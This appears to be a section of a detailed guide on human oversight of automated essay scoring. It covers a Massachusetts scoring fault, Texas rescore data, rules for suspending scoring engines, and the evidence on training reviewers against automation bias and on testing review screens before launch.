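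The 1,400 essays average nearly ten for each of the 145 affected districts, although the article describes the effect as one or two students per district. Even ten essays would be easy to miss if they came from different schools and grades.

The state had tested automated scoring long before the fault. Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) describes a study in which an engine rescored nearly 400,000 responses after the 2018 tests. An earlier pilot had found very high agreement with expert scorers. Such studies can show whether an engine scores well in normal conditions, but they can't detect a technical fault that occurs years later.

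The human check during scoring should have had a better chance of catching the error. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a computer gives the first score in grades three to eight, and people read 10% of the responses. In grade ten, a computer and a person both score every essay. The Lowell essay that got 0 was scored out of seven points, a maximum used only in grades three to five, so it was in the group with the 10% check.

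If people had read a random tenth of the affected essays, they would have seen about 140. The department hasn't explained why the human readings didn't reveal the fault. Staff may have looked at average agreement, which 140 wrong scores among 75,000 readings would barely change. Or people may have finished reading before the fault occurred. A rule that sends every very large disagreement to a named manager would help in the first case but not in the second.

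During the discrepancy period, the state gave districts preliminary scores and time to report problems. This exposed the fault because a teacher could see the essays and compared them with the scores. The two smaller errors could easily have passed for ordinary disagreement between scorers. The score of 0 was much harder to explain, so a reviewer should be able to escalate one extreme error without waiting for a second.

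### Finding everyone with the same problem

Cognia's search mattered more than the correction of the Lowell scores, because it helped students whose teachers hadn't noticed anything. A manager can start such a search by listing what the known cases share, such as the question, scoring date or software version, and then have people rescore everything that matches. She should also search by symptom, for instance by pulling every essay of more than 100 words that received 0.

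Rereading a random sample of the remaining essays gives limited evidence that the search was complete. If people reread 300 of them and find no further faults, the true rate could still be about 1%, which in Massachusetts would mean nearly 7,500 faulty essays outside the group of 1,400. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, people would need to reread about 3,000 essays and find no faults.

An unusual pattern in scores can also have a cause unrelated to the AI. In 2023, about 54% of Houston's fourth graders scored zero on the written part of the state test, up from about 5% in 2021, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024). Texas didn't introduce its scoring engine until December 2023. The test moved fully online between 2021 and 2023, so the new format is a more plausible cause.

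ATPE, an association of Texas educators, points out in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* that no third-grader in Texas got full credit for the extended written response in 2026. The engine might be too strict, but so might the rubric or the human scorers. A manager could have a panel score the strongest essays without seeing their original scores. If the panel gave some of them full credit, she could check whether a person or the engine had scored those essays too low.

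### When to suspend automated scoring

A testing body should decide before the test what would make it stop using the scoring engine. If it waits until a fault appears, the manager will have to choose between accepting an unknown number of wrong scores and delaying the results.

One trigger for suspending scoring can be the number of errors found in a random sample. Suppose an engine normally gets 4% of scores wrong, and people check 200 randomly chosen essays each week. They would expect to find about eight errors. The body could suspend scoring if they found 15 or more, which would happen by chance about once in 65 weeks at the normal error rate. In a given week, this rule would detect a doubling of the error rate to 8% a little under two-thirds of the time, and would almost always detect a tripling to 12%.

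That trigger would be almost useless for a fault like the one in Massachusetts, which affected about 0.2% of essays. A random sample of 200 would have a 69% chance of containing none of the affected essays. The body therefore needs a second trigger based on severity. If one essay has an extreme error and nobody can find out which others have it within two working days, the manager should suspend scoring for that question.

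Suspension also requires a realistic alternative. The Texas Education Agency estimates that scoring every response by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to KSAT. A state can't assemble that workforce in a week, but it can limit the suspension to one question, delay the results or release them as provisional. It should tell schools in advance which it would do.

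Human scoring needs the same triggers. Two decades before Texas adopted its scoring engine, *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say* (Galley, 2003) described a report that found a dramatic rise in human errors in standardised test results. If human scorers make more errors than the engine normally does, a long suspension of the engine would leave more students with wrong scores.

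### Challenging a result: the Texas rescores

Texas began hybrid scoring in December 2023. Districts can ask the state to rescore the written answers on its reading tests, and people carry out every rescore. A rescore can raise a student's score but can't lower it. If the score doesn't change, the district pays $50 for the test.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No state figure published |
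| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by the end of July |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 |

The figures for 2024 are hard to reconcile. The Longview News-Journal reported that Dallas alone requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year. The state and the district may have counted differently, so the growth from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain, but requests certainly rose sharply in 2026. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase to superintendents and the media telling more districts about the process.

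A rescore can change a student's school year. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring in 2025, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven of those students went from failing English to passing. Some avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. But the results came weeks after school had ended. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) notes that high-school scores now remain preliminary until July to give districts time to request rescores. Schools should also postpone any penalty, such as removal from a team, until a pending rescore is finished.

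#### Why the requests don't give an error rate

In 2026, the number of scores Texas raised was about 21% of the number districts had asked it to review. If some of those increases came from the state's automatic rescoring instead of requests, the success rate for requests was lower. The 21% is not an error rate for all Texas scores, because districts chose tests whose scores they expected to rise. Responses collected by KSAT show that the results depended heavily on how each district chose which tests to submit.

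| District, 2026 | Tests submitted | Scores raised | Fees for unchanged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% | About $168,000 |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 (24%) | $22,650 |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 (75%) | $50 |
| North East | 0 | – | – |

The fees are calculated from the $50 charge. Even within Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, scores improved on 29% of the tests from grades three to eight, compared with 8% of the high-school English tests. The engine may have scored the younger students' essays less accurately, or staff may have chosen those essays more carefully.

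Nearly 90% of the districts and charter networks that submitted requests had at least one score raised. That could happen without widespread error, because a district that submitted ten tests, each with a one-in-five chance of improving, would have an 89% chance of at least one increase.

The agency prefers a different figure, that less than 0.5% of open-ended responses on the reading tests had their scores changed. This can't be an error rate either, because most responses never received a second reading and the calculation counts them as correct.

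The rule that scores can't fall can also make ordinary disagreement between scorers look like correction. Suppose the state rescored 1,000 essays that already had reasonable scores, and the second scorers gave 700 the same score, 150 a higher one and 150 a lower one. The state would raise 150 scores and lower none, so it would appear to have corrected 15% of the essays, even though the two groups of scorers were equally strict. The state has good reason not to lower a student's score on appeal, since families might otherwise be afraid to ask. But it should still record the lower scores, so that it can tell correction from disagreement.

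#### Comparing people with the engine

In 2026, Texas was about 2.2 times as likely to raise a score given by a person as one given by a computer. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores and people 42%, but computers score about three-quarters of all responses.

That doesn't show that people were worse either. Texas sends human scorers the responses that are hardest for the engine, and two good readers are more likely to disagree about those. Districts also didn't select responses at random from either source. For a fair comparison, the state could have both the engine and human scorers rate every response in a random sample. A panel that saw neither score would then set the benchmark, and scores could go up or down. Texas could start with the random tenth of responses it already sends to people.

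The 42% matters for the appeal procedure because a student whose essay a person scored too low needs a rescore as much as one whose essay the engine got wrong. Duncan Klussmann, a former Texas superintendent, wanted score reports to tell parents whether a computer, a person or both had scored their child's writing. This would help families understand the result, but how an essay was scored shouldn't determine who can appeal.

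### Who is left out when districts choose

The fee makes speculative rescoring requests expensive. If a score has a 34% chance of rising, the district pays an average of about $97 per increase. At a 10% chance, it pays $450. ATPE's *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* argues that districts must either accept flawed scores or take on this cost. ATPE advocates for educators, but the problem is real for a district with little money.

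Districts also have reasons to request rescores for students whose scores affect school ratings. North East, a San Antonio district, made no requests after deciding that they wouldn't benefit scores or campus ratings. Northside, also in San Antonio, used a model to identify campuses and submitted 60 tests from one of them. Three of those students reached a higher performance level. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five campuses. A district gains little by requesting a rescore for a student in the middle of a performance level, even though the student may deserve two more points, and nobody has a reason to request one for a student whose score is too high.

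Texas has removed part of this problem. The state now automatically rescores the essay on a reading test, for free, if the student is one point from the next performance level. A new law requires this from 2027–28, but the Texas Education Agency started with the December 2025 tests. In Northside, automatic rescoring affected 23% of reading tests in grades three to eight. KSAT also reports that Somerset found the state had already rescored most of the responses its schools had planned to submit.

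Automatic rescoring still leaves out students whose scores contain large errors. The Lowell essay was scored six points too low, and an error that large may put a student well outside the one-point margin. Some Texas districts used the money they saved to request rescores for more students, and one submitted those who were two points short. A student with the same score in a district that made no requests did not get a second reading.

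A state can avoid this dependence on districts by reviewing everyone's answers to a question. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that Texas content experts rescored brief typed answers, such as a number or phrase, in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams. Roughly 27,000 exams (about 1.7%) gained points, around twice as many as the reading rescores had raised. One Galveston middle school's D rating rose six points to 75. The engine hadn't scored the typed answers, so the result isn't evidence about automated essay scoring, but it shows how many errors can remain when a state corrects only challenged scores.

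Klussmann also wanted teachers and parents to be able to request a rescore. That would help a student whose district decides not to act, as long as parents don't have to pay in advance. A testing body that needs to limit requests could ask for one sentence on what the scoring seems to have missed. Staff should help parents who struggle to write one, since the requirement would otherwise favour confident and well-educated families.

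### A model procedure

This procedure is for a testing body that scores about 100,000 essays. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the deadlines and thresholds are starting points for the body to adjust to its own error rates and staffing.

| | Override | Escalation | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The reviewer assigned to the work | Any reviewer, teacher or school | A student, parent, teacher or school |
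| Evidence needed | The work and the rubric | Two similar errors, or one error of at least half the scale | One sentence about what seems wrong |
| Deadline | Immediately | A reply in one working day and a decision in five | A new score in ten working days |
| What staff record | Both scores, the reviewer, the time and any reason code | The examples, the cause, the search and the decision | Who or what gave the first score, both scores and the reason for any change |
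| Similar cases | The scoring manager counts codes weekly | The manager searches for every affected student | The manager escalates any technical fault or misread rubric |

1. **Reasons.** The software asks for a reason after a random tenth of decisions, whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or not. Reviewers always give one for a fail or another serious outcome.
2. **Second signature.** Two reviewers score the work independently before a serious outcome takes effect. If they disagree, a third decides.
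3. **Corrections.** A correction replaces the original result wherever people can see it. The manager confirms within one working day that everyone who received the old result has received the new one.
4. **Suspension.** The manager stops automated scoring of a question if a random sample of 200 contains 15 or more wrong scores, or if she can't establish the extent of an extreme error within two working days. She doesn't need the vendor's consent. People then score the question, or the body delays its results.
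5. **Search.** The manager identifies what the known cases share, has people rescore every matching response, and checks a random sample of the rest. She includes students whose schools haven't complained.
6. **Restart.** Someone other than the manager and the vendor approves the restart, after the engine has correctly scored the affected responses and passed a new random sample.
7. **Rescoring.** The new scorer doesn't see the old score. A student's score can't fall on appeal, but staff record when the new scorer would have lowered it. Requests are free, and essays within one point of a pass get a rescore automatically.
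8. **Waiting.** Results remain provisional until the period for challenges ends. The school imposes no penalty while a challenge is open.
9. **Human scoring.** The same rules apply when a person gave the first score.

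## Training reviewers

An override procedure protects students only if reviewers notice that a score is wrong. Schools can try several kinds of training to help them notice. General AI literacy training covers how AI systems work and where they fail. A warning tells reviewers, just before they start, that the AI may be wrong. In error practice, reviewers check outputs that contain known mistakes and then find out which ones they missed. In rubric calibration, they score sample essays until their scores match those of experienced scorers.

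None of the studies in this section tested teachers who were grading. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (August 2026) reports that the researchers who ran the Greek experiment are developing a programme to train teachers in overseeing AI. They have not announced any results. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, said there that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training must "show them specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The evidence mostly supports her view, although it comes from pupils, students and doctors.

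### General AI literacy

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text on Estonian students in their last year of school. The text explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. A control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of those answers were wrong.

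| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 17 |
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. On average, students who read the full text accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong answers than those in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected about 0.7 more right answers, a difference that was significant.

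With only 36 students, the trial can't rule out an effect of the text on over-reliance. Based on the published figures, the text could have changed the share of wrong answers students accepted by anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text just made students warier of ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced over-reliance. But the interval is wide enough that the text could have made students equally warier of right and wrong answers.

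Slowing down was also only a partial remedy. Students who took longer over the answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The researchers left out five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds. Some staff will likewise skim a page about AI that their school emails them.

A two-hour workshop did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who attended the workshop with 40 who did not. Pupils in the workshop learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a chatbot prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

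Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

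Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, but not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act when they noticed a problem, for example by asking another question.

The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources. A reviewer has a different task, which is to compare a finished score with an essay. Her equivalent of a follow-up question is to reread the paragraph that the score depends on.

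People can still follow wrong advice after long training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each of the 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three of the cases.

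Doctors who received only sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This probably understates the effect of wrong advice, because the second group also received sound advice on three of the six cases. If their scores on those three were unaffected, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would correspond to about 23 points on the other three. The effect may also be understated because only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

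The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, and the doctors might have done even worse without it. But a university can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that its examiners will catch wrong marks.

A later trial using a similar method suggests that trained people still benefit from a better interface. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors trained in AI, all of whom saw ChatGPT's advice. Half also saw its accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. A traffic light may also work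 less well for marking, because the three models in the psychology study usually erred in the same direction. If they all mark a strong essay too low, the light will be green even though the score is wrong.

### Warnings and calls for scepticism

A warning costs much less than a workshop. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each image, but it was always wrong about one type of image, which had a 60/40 split. After 60 images, participants classified 25 more without the AI.

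In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments used a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

| | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | Afterwards, warned | Afterwards, not warned |
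|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 ("20% are wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, the warning also did not visibly worsen performance on images where the AI was right. But the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted images, when people without a warning began to follow the AI more. Participants who read "80% are correct" made errors 20% of the time, compared with 13% for those who read "20% are wrong". That difference was not significant, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that schools should state how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right.

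The results of Vicente and Matute's third experiment are less encouraging, because the warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. People who never saw any advice misclassified only 4% of the same images. The warning may have helped more after the AI stopped giving advice, but that difference is borderline statistically significant based on the published averages.

People also can't tell when an AI is wrong just from knowing how often it is wrong. In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They still followed its wrong advice more often than the other groups did.

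Urging reviewers more strongly to be sceptical can worsen their performance. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online sorted geometric shapes into categories or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate partway through. Participants told to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

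The reason is unclear. Peters said the instruction had hardly any effect on how people used the advice, according to a summary by TRR 318, the research programme behind the study. Trying to question every suggestion may have distracted people from the pictures. A scorer who has to justify her trust in every AI score could likewise give less attention to the essay.

### When doubt helps

These results are compatible because a person who rejects the AI's answer has to replace it with her own. In the tissue experiments, the rule was simple and the evidence was easy to see, so people who looked for themselves were nearly always right, and a warning was likely to help.

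The maths puzzles were much harder. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times, but 47 of those times they then chose another wrong answer, even though the researchers had removed ChatGPT's from the options. For these students, more suspicion would mostly have replaced one wrong answer with another. The geometric shapes could also be difficult, and some people in pilot tests never worked out the sorting rules.

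Some AI scoring errors are easier to catch than others. A scorer can easily see that an AI has given 0 to a full page of relevant argument, and a reminder to look may be enough. It is harder to judge whether an essay's evidence is strong enough for 2 points or only 1. She needs a firm grasp of the rubric to decide that, and a warning doesn't help.

The studies also measured different things. Clerc and colleagues recorded how pupils handled prompts, a skill they had practised in the workshop with other examples. Puppart and Aru recorded whether students accepted a finished answer, which is closer to what a reviewer does. A school shouldn't expect a workshop on prompting to improve the checking of scores.

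A school also should not judge training by what staff say about it afterwards. Feedback can show whether staff liked the course, but the school can only find out whether it worked by checking their decisions on AI outputs known to be right or wrong. In the French study, pupils' opinions of AI and of their own thinking habits did not predict their scores. In Estonia, students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but did not make better use of its answers. The Greek teachers who felt confident with technology were no safer from over-reliance.

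### Practising on errors

The best evidence for letting trainees experience an aid's errors comes from simulations of industrial control. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, half the students also experienced two real faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

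In the main session, the aid worked properly for the first nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups hardly differed, presumably because by then everyone had experienced a failure.

The training did not carry over to a different kind of error. At the end, when the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, about 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. Participants checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not become more watchful when it raised no alarm.

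This suggests that schools should have reviewers practise on every kind of error they will be expected to catch. Reviewers who practise only on essays with wrong scores may not learn to look for copied work that a plagiarism checker missed. Practising only on scores that are too high may also leave them unprepared for scores that are too low. The spacecraft experiments didn't test that last point, but the Greek results are a reason to take it seriously.

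The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had earlier checked 89% of the relevant information, compared with 49% for the others. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had opened everything they needed to prove it wrong. Similarly, software can record that a scorer scrolled to the end of an essay without showing whether she understood it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The spacecraft results don't contradict this, since some students with error practice still missed faults and most still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Training may make such mistakes less frequent, but schools should plan for the ones that remain. The spacecraft experiment also had very small groups, and its main session was on the same day as the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit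 lasts.

### Qualifying scorers when an AI score is on view

Large testing programmes already have a system for training human scorers. Scorers usually study the rubric with example essays for each score, practise on more essays, and then take a qualifying test on essays whose scores experienced staff have agreed. Those who match too few of the agreed scores have to train again or can't score. Once live scoring begins, supervisors reread some of each scorer's work and test scorers on more essays with agreed scores, because people gradually become stricter or more lenient. Scorers whose standards have shifted review the example essays before continuing.

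Passing a qualifying test is enough if scorers never see the AI's score, as in New Zealand's writing test, but not if they do. In the tissue experiments, participants had to classify at least five of six practice images correctly before they could start. In the third experiment, they still made the AI's mistake about a third of the time.

An ordinary qualifying test can also fail to detect over-reliance on AI scores. Suppose a testing body shows scorers the AI's scores during a test of 20 essays and requires them to match at least 80% of the agreed scores. If the AI is right on 18 essays, a scorer who accepts every AI score gets 90% and passes without reading the essays.

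The testing body needs to test scorers without the AI first, to check that they know the rubric. It can then test them on other essays that come with AI scores, half of which are wrong. A scorer who accepts every AI score, or rejects every one, will get 50%. The testing body should report each scorer's results separately for right and wrong AI scores.

One test gives only a rough measure of an individual. A scorer who tends to accept 30% of wrong AI scores could easily, by chance, accept anywhere from one to six of the ten wrong scores in a test. Her result is useful for coaching, but it is weak grounds for dismissing her or ranking her against colleagues.

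### A proposed half-day course

The following course is a proposal for about 20 scorers or teachers who see AI scores in their work. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It needs 24 essays for which experienced scorers have agreed on the right score. The essays are divided into two equally difficult sets, A and B. In each set, the AI gave three essays too high a score, three too low a score and six the right one. The errors should come from the software staff will use, so that they practise on mistakes they are likely to meet.

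| Part | Minutes | What reviewers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 30 | Discuss example essays, especially borderline ones | Indirect: in hard tasks, people who rejected wrong advice often had no better answer |
| Scoring unaided | 50 | Half the group scores set A and half set B, without AI | Needed as a comparison |
| Break | 15 | | |
| Scoring with AI | 50 | Each half scores the other set on the normal screen, with AI scores | Error practice reduced some errors in small process-control experiments |
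| Own results | 30 | See which wrong AI scores they kept and which right ones they changed | Reasonable, but none of these studies tested such feedback on its own |
| Override and escalation | 35 | Change a score, then report two essays with the same error | Indirect: the French workshop practised actions as well as explaining AI |
| Repeat, after about six weeks | 60 | Score 12 new essays with AI and see the results | Untested: the French researchers measured effects only after two days |

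Medical schools are already trying something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot.

The trainer should tell reviewers at the start that half of the AI scores in the exercise are wrong and explain how often the software is wrong in normal use. Otherwise they may believe the software is wrong half the time and start rejecting good scores. A long lecture on the AI's weaknesses could have the same effect, so a few minutes on its most common mistakes, such as pulling marks towards the middle, is enough.

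In the results session, a scorer might learn that she kept four of the six wrong scores and changed one of the six right ones. If three of the four were too low, the trainer can ask what stopped her from raising them. Six essays are too few to show that she generally defers to harsh scores, but by answering the question she examines particular decisions, as Megalokonomou recommends.

The trainer can also combine the whole group's results. Across both sets, the 20 people do a total of 240 readings of essays that the AI scored wrongly, 120 with the AI's score and 120 without it. They do the same number of each for essays that the AI scored correctly. Suppose the results are as follows.

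| | Wrong final scores, unaided | Wrong final scores, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong (120 readings each) | 36 (30%) | 66 (55%) |
| AI was right (120 readings each) | 24 (20%) | 12 (10%) |
| Total | 60 | 78 |

Seeing the AI's score made this group less accurate overall, but only because half the AI scores were wrong. If the AI were wrong on 5% of essays and people behaved the same way, they would give about 205 wrong scores per 1,000 essays without AI and about 123 with it. The trainer should present both calculations so that staff don't conclude that ignoring the AI is always safer.

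Reviewers should do the override exercise in the software and on the form they will use at work. The trainer can give each reviewer two essays in which the AI made the same mistake, such as overlooking the student's answer to an opposing view, and see whether the reviewer reports the pattern as well as correcting the scores. Staff who handle flags need a different version of the course, with false flags, correct flags and unflagged work that contains a problem.

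Six weeks is a guess at when reviewers will need a refresher. A testing body could hold it earlier if its scorers' performance declines sooner, and it should repeat the exercise whenever the software changes. To test whether the course works, it could train half its scorers, have everyone score the same 12 essays, and then train the rest.

The course takes 70 hours in total for 20 people, about the time needed to read 1,050 essays at four minutes each. Three experienced scorers would also need around five hours between them to score the 24 practice essays. A testing body can spread that time over many thousands of essays. A small school with a few hundred essays a year would probably protect its students better by using the time to read their work without seeing the AI's scores.

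## Testing with users before launch and monitoring afterwards

The half-day course shows each scorer which wrong AI scores she kept. A testing body can use the same method before launch to test its whole setup, including the screen, the instructions and the workload. After launch, it can mix known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, into live work to see whether reviewers catch them.

### What surveys and accuracy reports leave out

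Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge a screen, just as they are for a training course. Reviewers don't know when they have accepted a wrong score, and in the meal experiment people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked least.

A school whose teachers see an AI's scores also needs to know how many of the AI's errors they correct, which a report on the AI's accuracy doesn't show. The Texas Education Agency found, on a random sample, that its engine met the agency's performance criteria on every question it scored in spring 2024. That is useful evidence about the scores before anyone reviews them. But if an engine gets 40 of 1,000 essays wrong, its accuracy is 96% whether reviewers correct 35 of those scores or none.

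### What schools can borrow from medical devices

A hospital pump that works correctly can still harm a patient if a nurse misreads its screen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises manufacturers, in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), to test devices with the people who will use them. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62366-1 (2015) sets out a similar process. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026, but the consultancy Research Collective reports in *Revised human factors guidance* that the process is largely unchanged.

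The FDA distinguishes formative tests from validation tests. Formative tests take place while designers can still change the product easily. They can involve a rough mock-up and a handful of people, who say what they are thinking as they work. Validation is the final test, and it uses the finished design under realistic conditions. Participants don't think aloud during validation, because doing so would change how they behave. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Classroom teachers and employed scorers would count as two groups, because they do different work.

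Several details of the FDA's approach also apply to schools. The organisers define success for each task in advance and give participants the same training that real users will get. They then wait at least an hour, sometimes days, before the test, because people forget what they have learned. They also include rare tasks with serious consequences, which in a school might be noticing that a full essay has received a 0. If participants fail, the FDA doesn't accept a promise of extra training or clearer instructions unless the manufacturer has tested that remedy too. Schools would benefit from the same rule, because reminding staff is the easiest response to a failed test but often a weak one.

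The FDA's standard for passing its final test does not suit schools reviewing essay scores. The test has no numerical threshold, because its purpose is to find the causes of serious errors and remove them from the design. Essay reviewers will always miss some wrong scores, so a school has to decide how many misses it can accept. It also has to establish which scores are wrong, whereas an observer in a device test can often see that a nurse has connected the wrong tube.

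### Small tests that find misreadings

Before a university shows lecturers an AI-writing percentage, it can test the display on five of them using a printout of the screen. The organiser points to the number and asks, "What does 40% mean here?" For a detector like Turnitin's, a correct answer is that the software classed about 40% of the long-form prose as AI-generated. A lecturer who answers "There's a 40% chance she cheated" has misread the number and would probably misread it with a real student too.

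The FDA recommends open, neutral questions for this purpose. "Does 40% mean the student probably cheated?" is a poor question because it suggests an answer. Better follow-ups are "What would you do next?" and "What would it mean if there were no number?" If two of the five lecturers misread the percentage, the designer can replace it with "The software classed about 600 of 1,500 words as AI-generated" and test the new version with five other people.

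A test with five users can miss many problems. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Every group of 15 found at least 90%. Those figures come from one piece of software, and the FDA warns that no formula gives the right number of testers for another. Several rounds of five, with changes between them, are probably more useful than one round of 15, because a change can introduce a new misreading.

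### A final test with a pass mark

This plan is for a testing body whose scorers see AI scores. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 30 working scorers who had no part in the design: 15 see the AI's scores and 15 score without AI |
| Workload | 200 essays each over two days, at the normal quota |
| Training | The normal training, at least a day earlier |
| Wrong AI scores | 20, five of each type in the next table |
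| Right AI scores | 180, to expose needless overrides |
| Afterwards | Questions about what the screen means, then an interview about each error |

A panel first agrees on a score for every essay without seeing the AI's, and decides how much disagreement is acceptable. Tes, an education magazine, gives the example of a 20-mark question on which an examiner may award anything from 13 to 16, while 12 counts as an error. Every seeded score should lie outside the accepted range. A reviewer who changes a seeded score has caught the error only if her final score falls inside that range.

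An error is obvious if a quick look would expose it and subtle if finding it takes a careful reading. Even a large error can be subtle. Suppose the two groups produce these results.

| Seeded error | Example | Wrong final scores, with AI | Wrong final scores, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, obvious | A full, relevant essay gets 0 | 3 of 75 | 1 of 75 |
| Lenient, obvious | An essay on the wrong topic gets 4 | 6 of 75 | 1 of 75 |
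| Harsh, subtle | The AI misses an answer to an opposing view | 33 of 75 | 30 of 75 |
| Lenient, subtle | A fluent essay gets 5, but its examples don't support its claim | 18 of 75 | 4 of 75 |
| All | | 60 of 300 | 36 of 300 |

Scorers with AI caught 80% of the seeded errors overall, but only 56% of the subtle harsh errors. The screen would have passed if the body had set only an overall pass mark of 80%, but failed if it had also required 70% for each type of error.

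Scorers in the comparison group, who worked without AI, got nearly as many of those essays wrong, so the rubric probably needs work. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, describes revisions to rubric wording that improved agreement between scorers by up to 30%. The AI caused more errors on the fluent essays, where wrong scores rose from 4 to 18 with AI. A better screen might help there, for example by leaving the evidence row blank for the scorer to judge.

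The body also needs to limit how many needless overrides reviewers can make and still pass. Suppose the AI will get 4% of scores wrong in normal use. Reviewers who catch 80% of those errors correct 32 scores in every 1,000. If they also wrongly change 3.3% of the 960 correct scores, they introduce as many errors as they fix, so the limit has to be well below that. If the 15 scorers wrongly change 54 of their 2,700 correct scores, or 2%, that rate would add about 19 errors per 1,000 scores in normal use, fewer than the 32 they correct.

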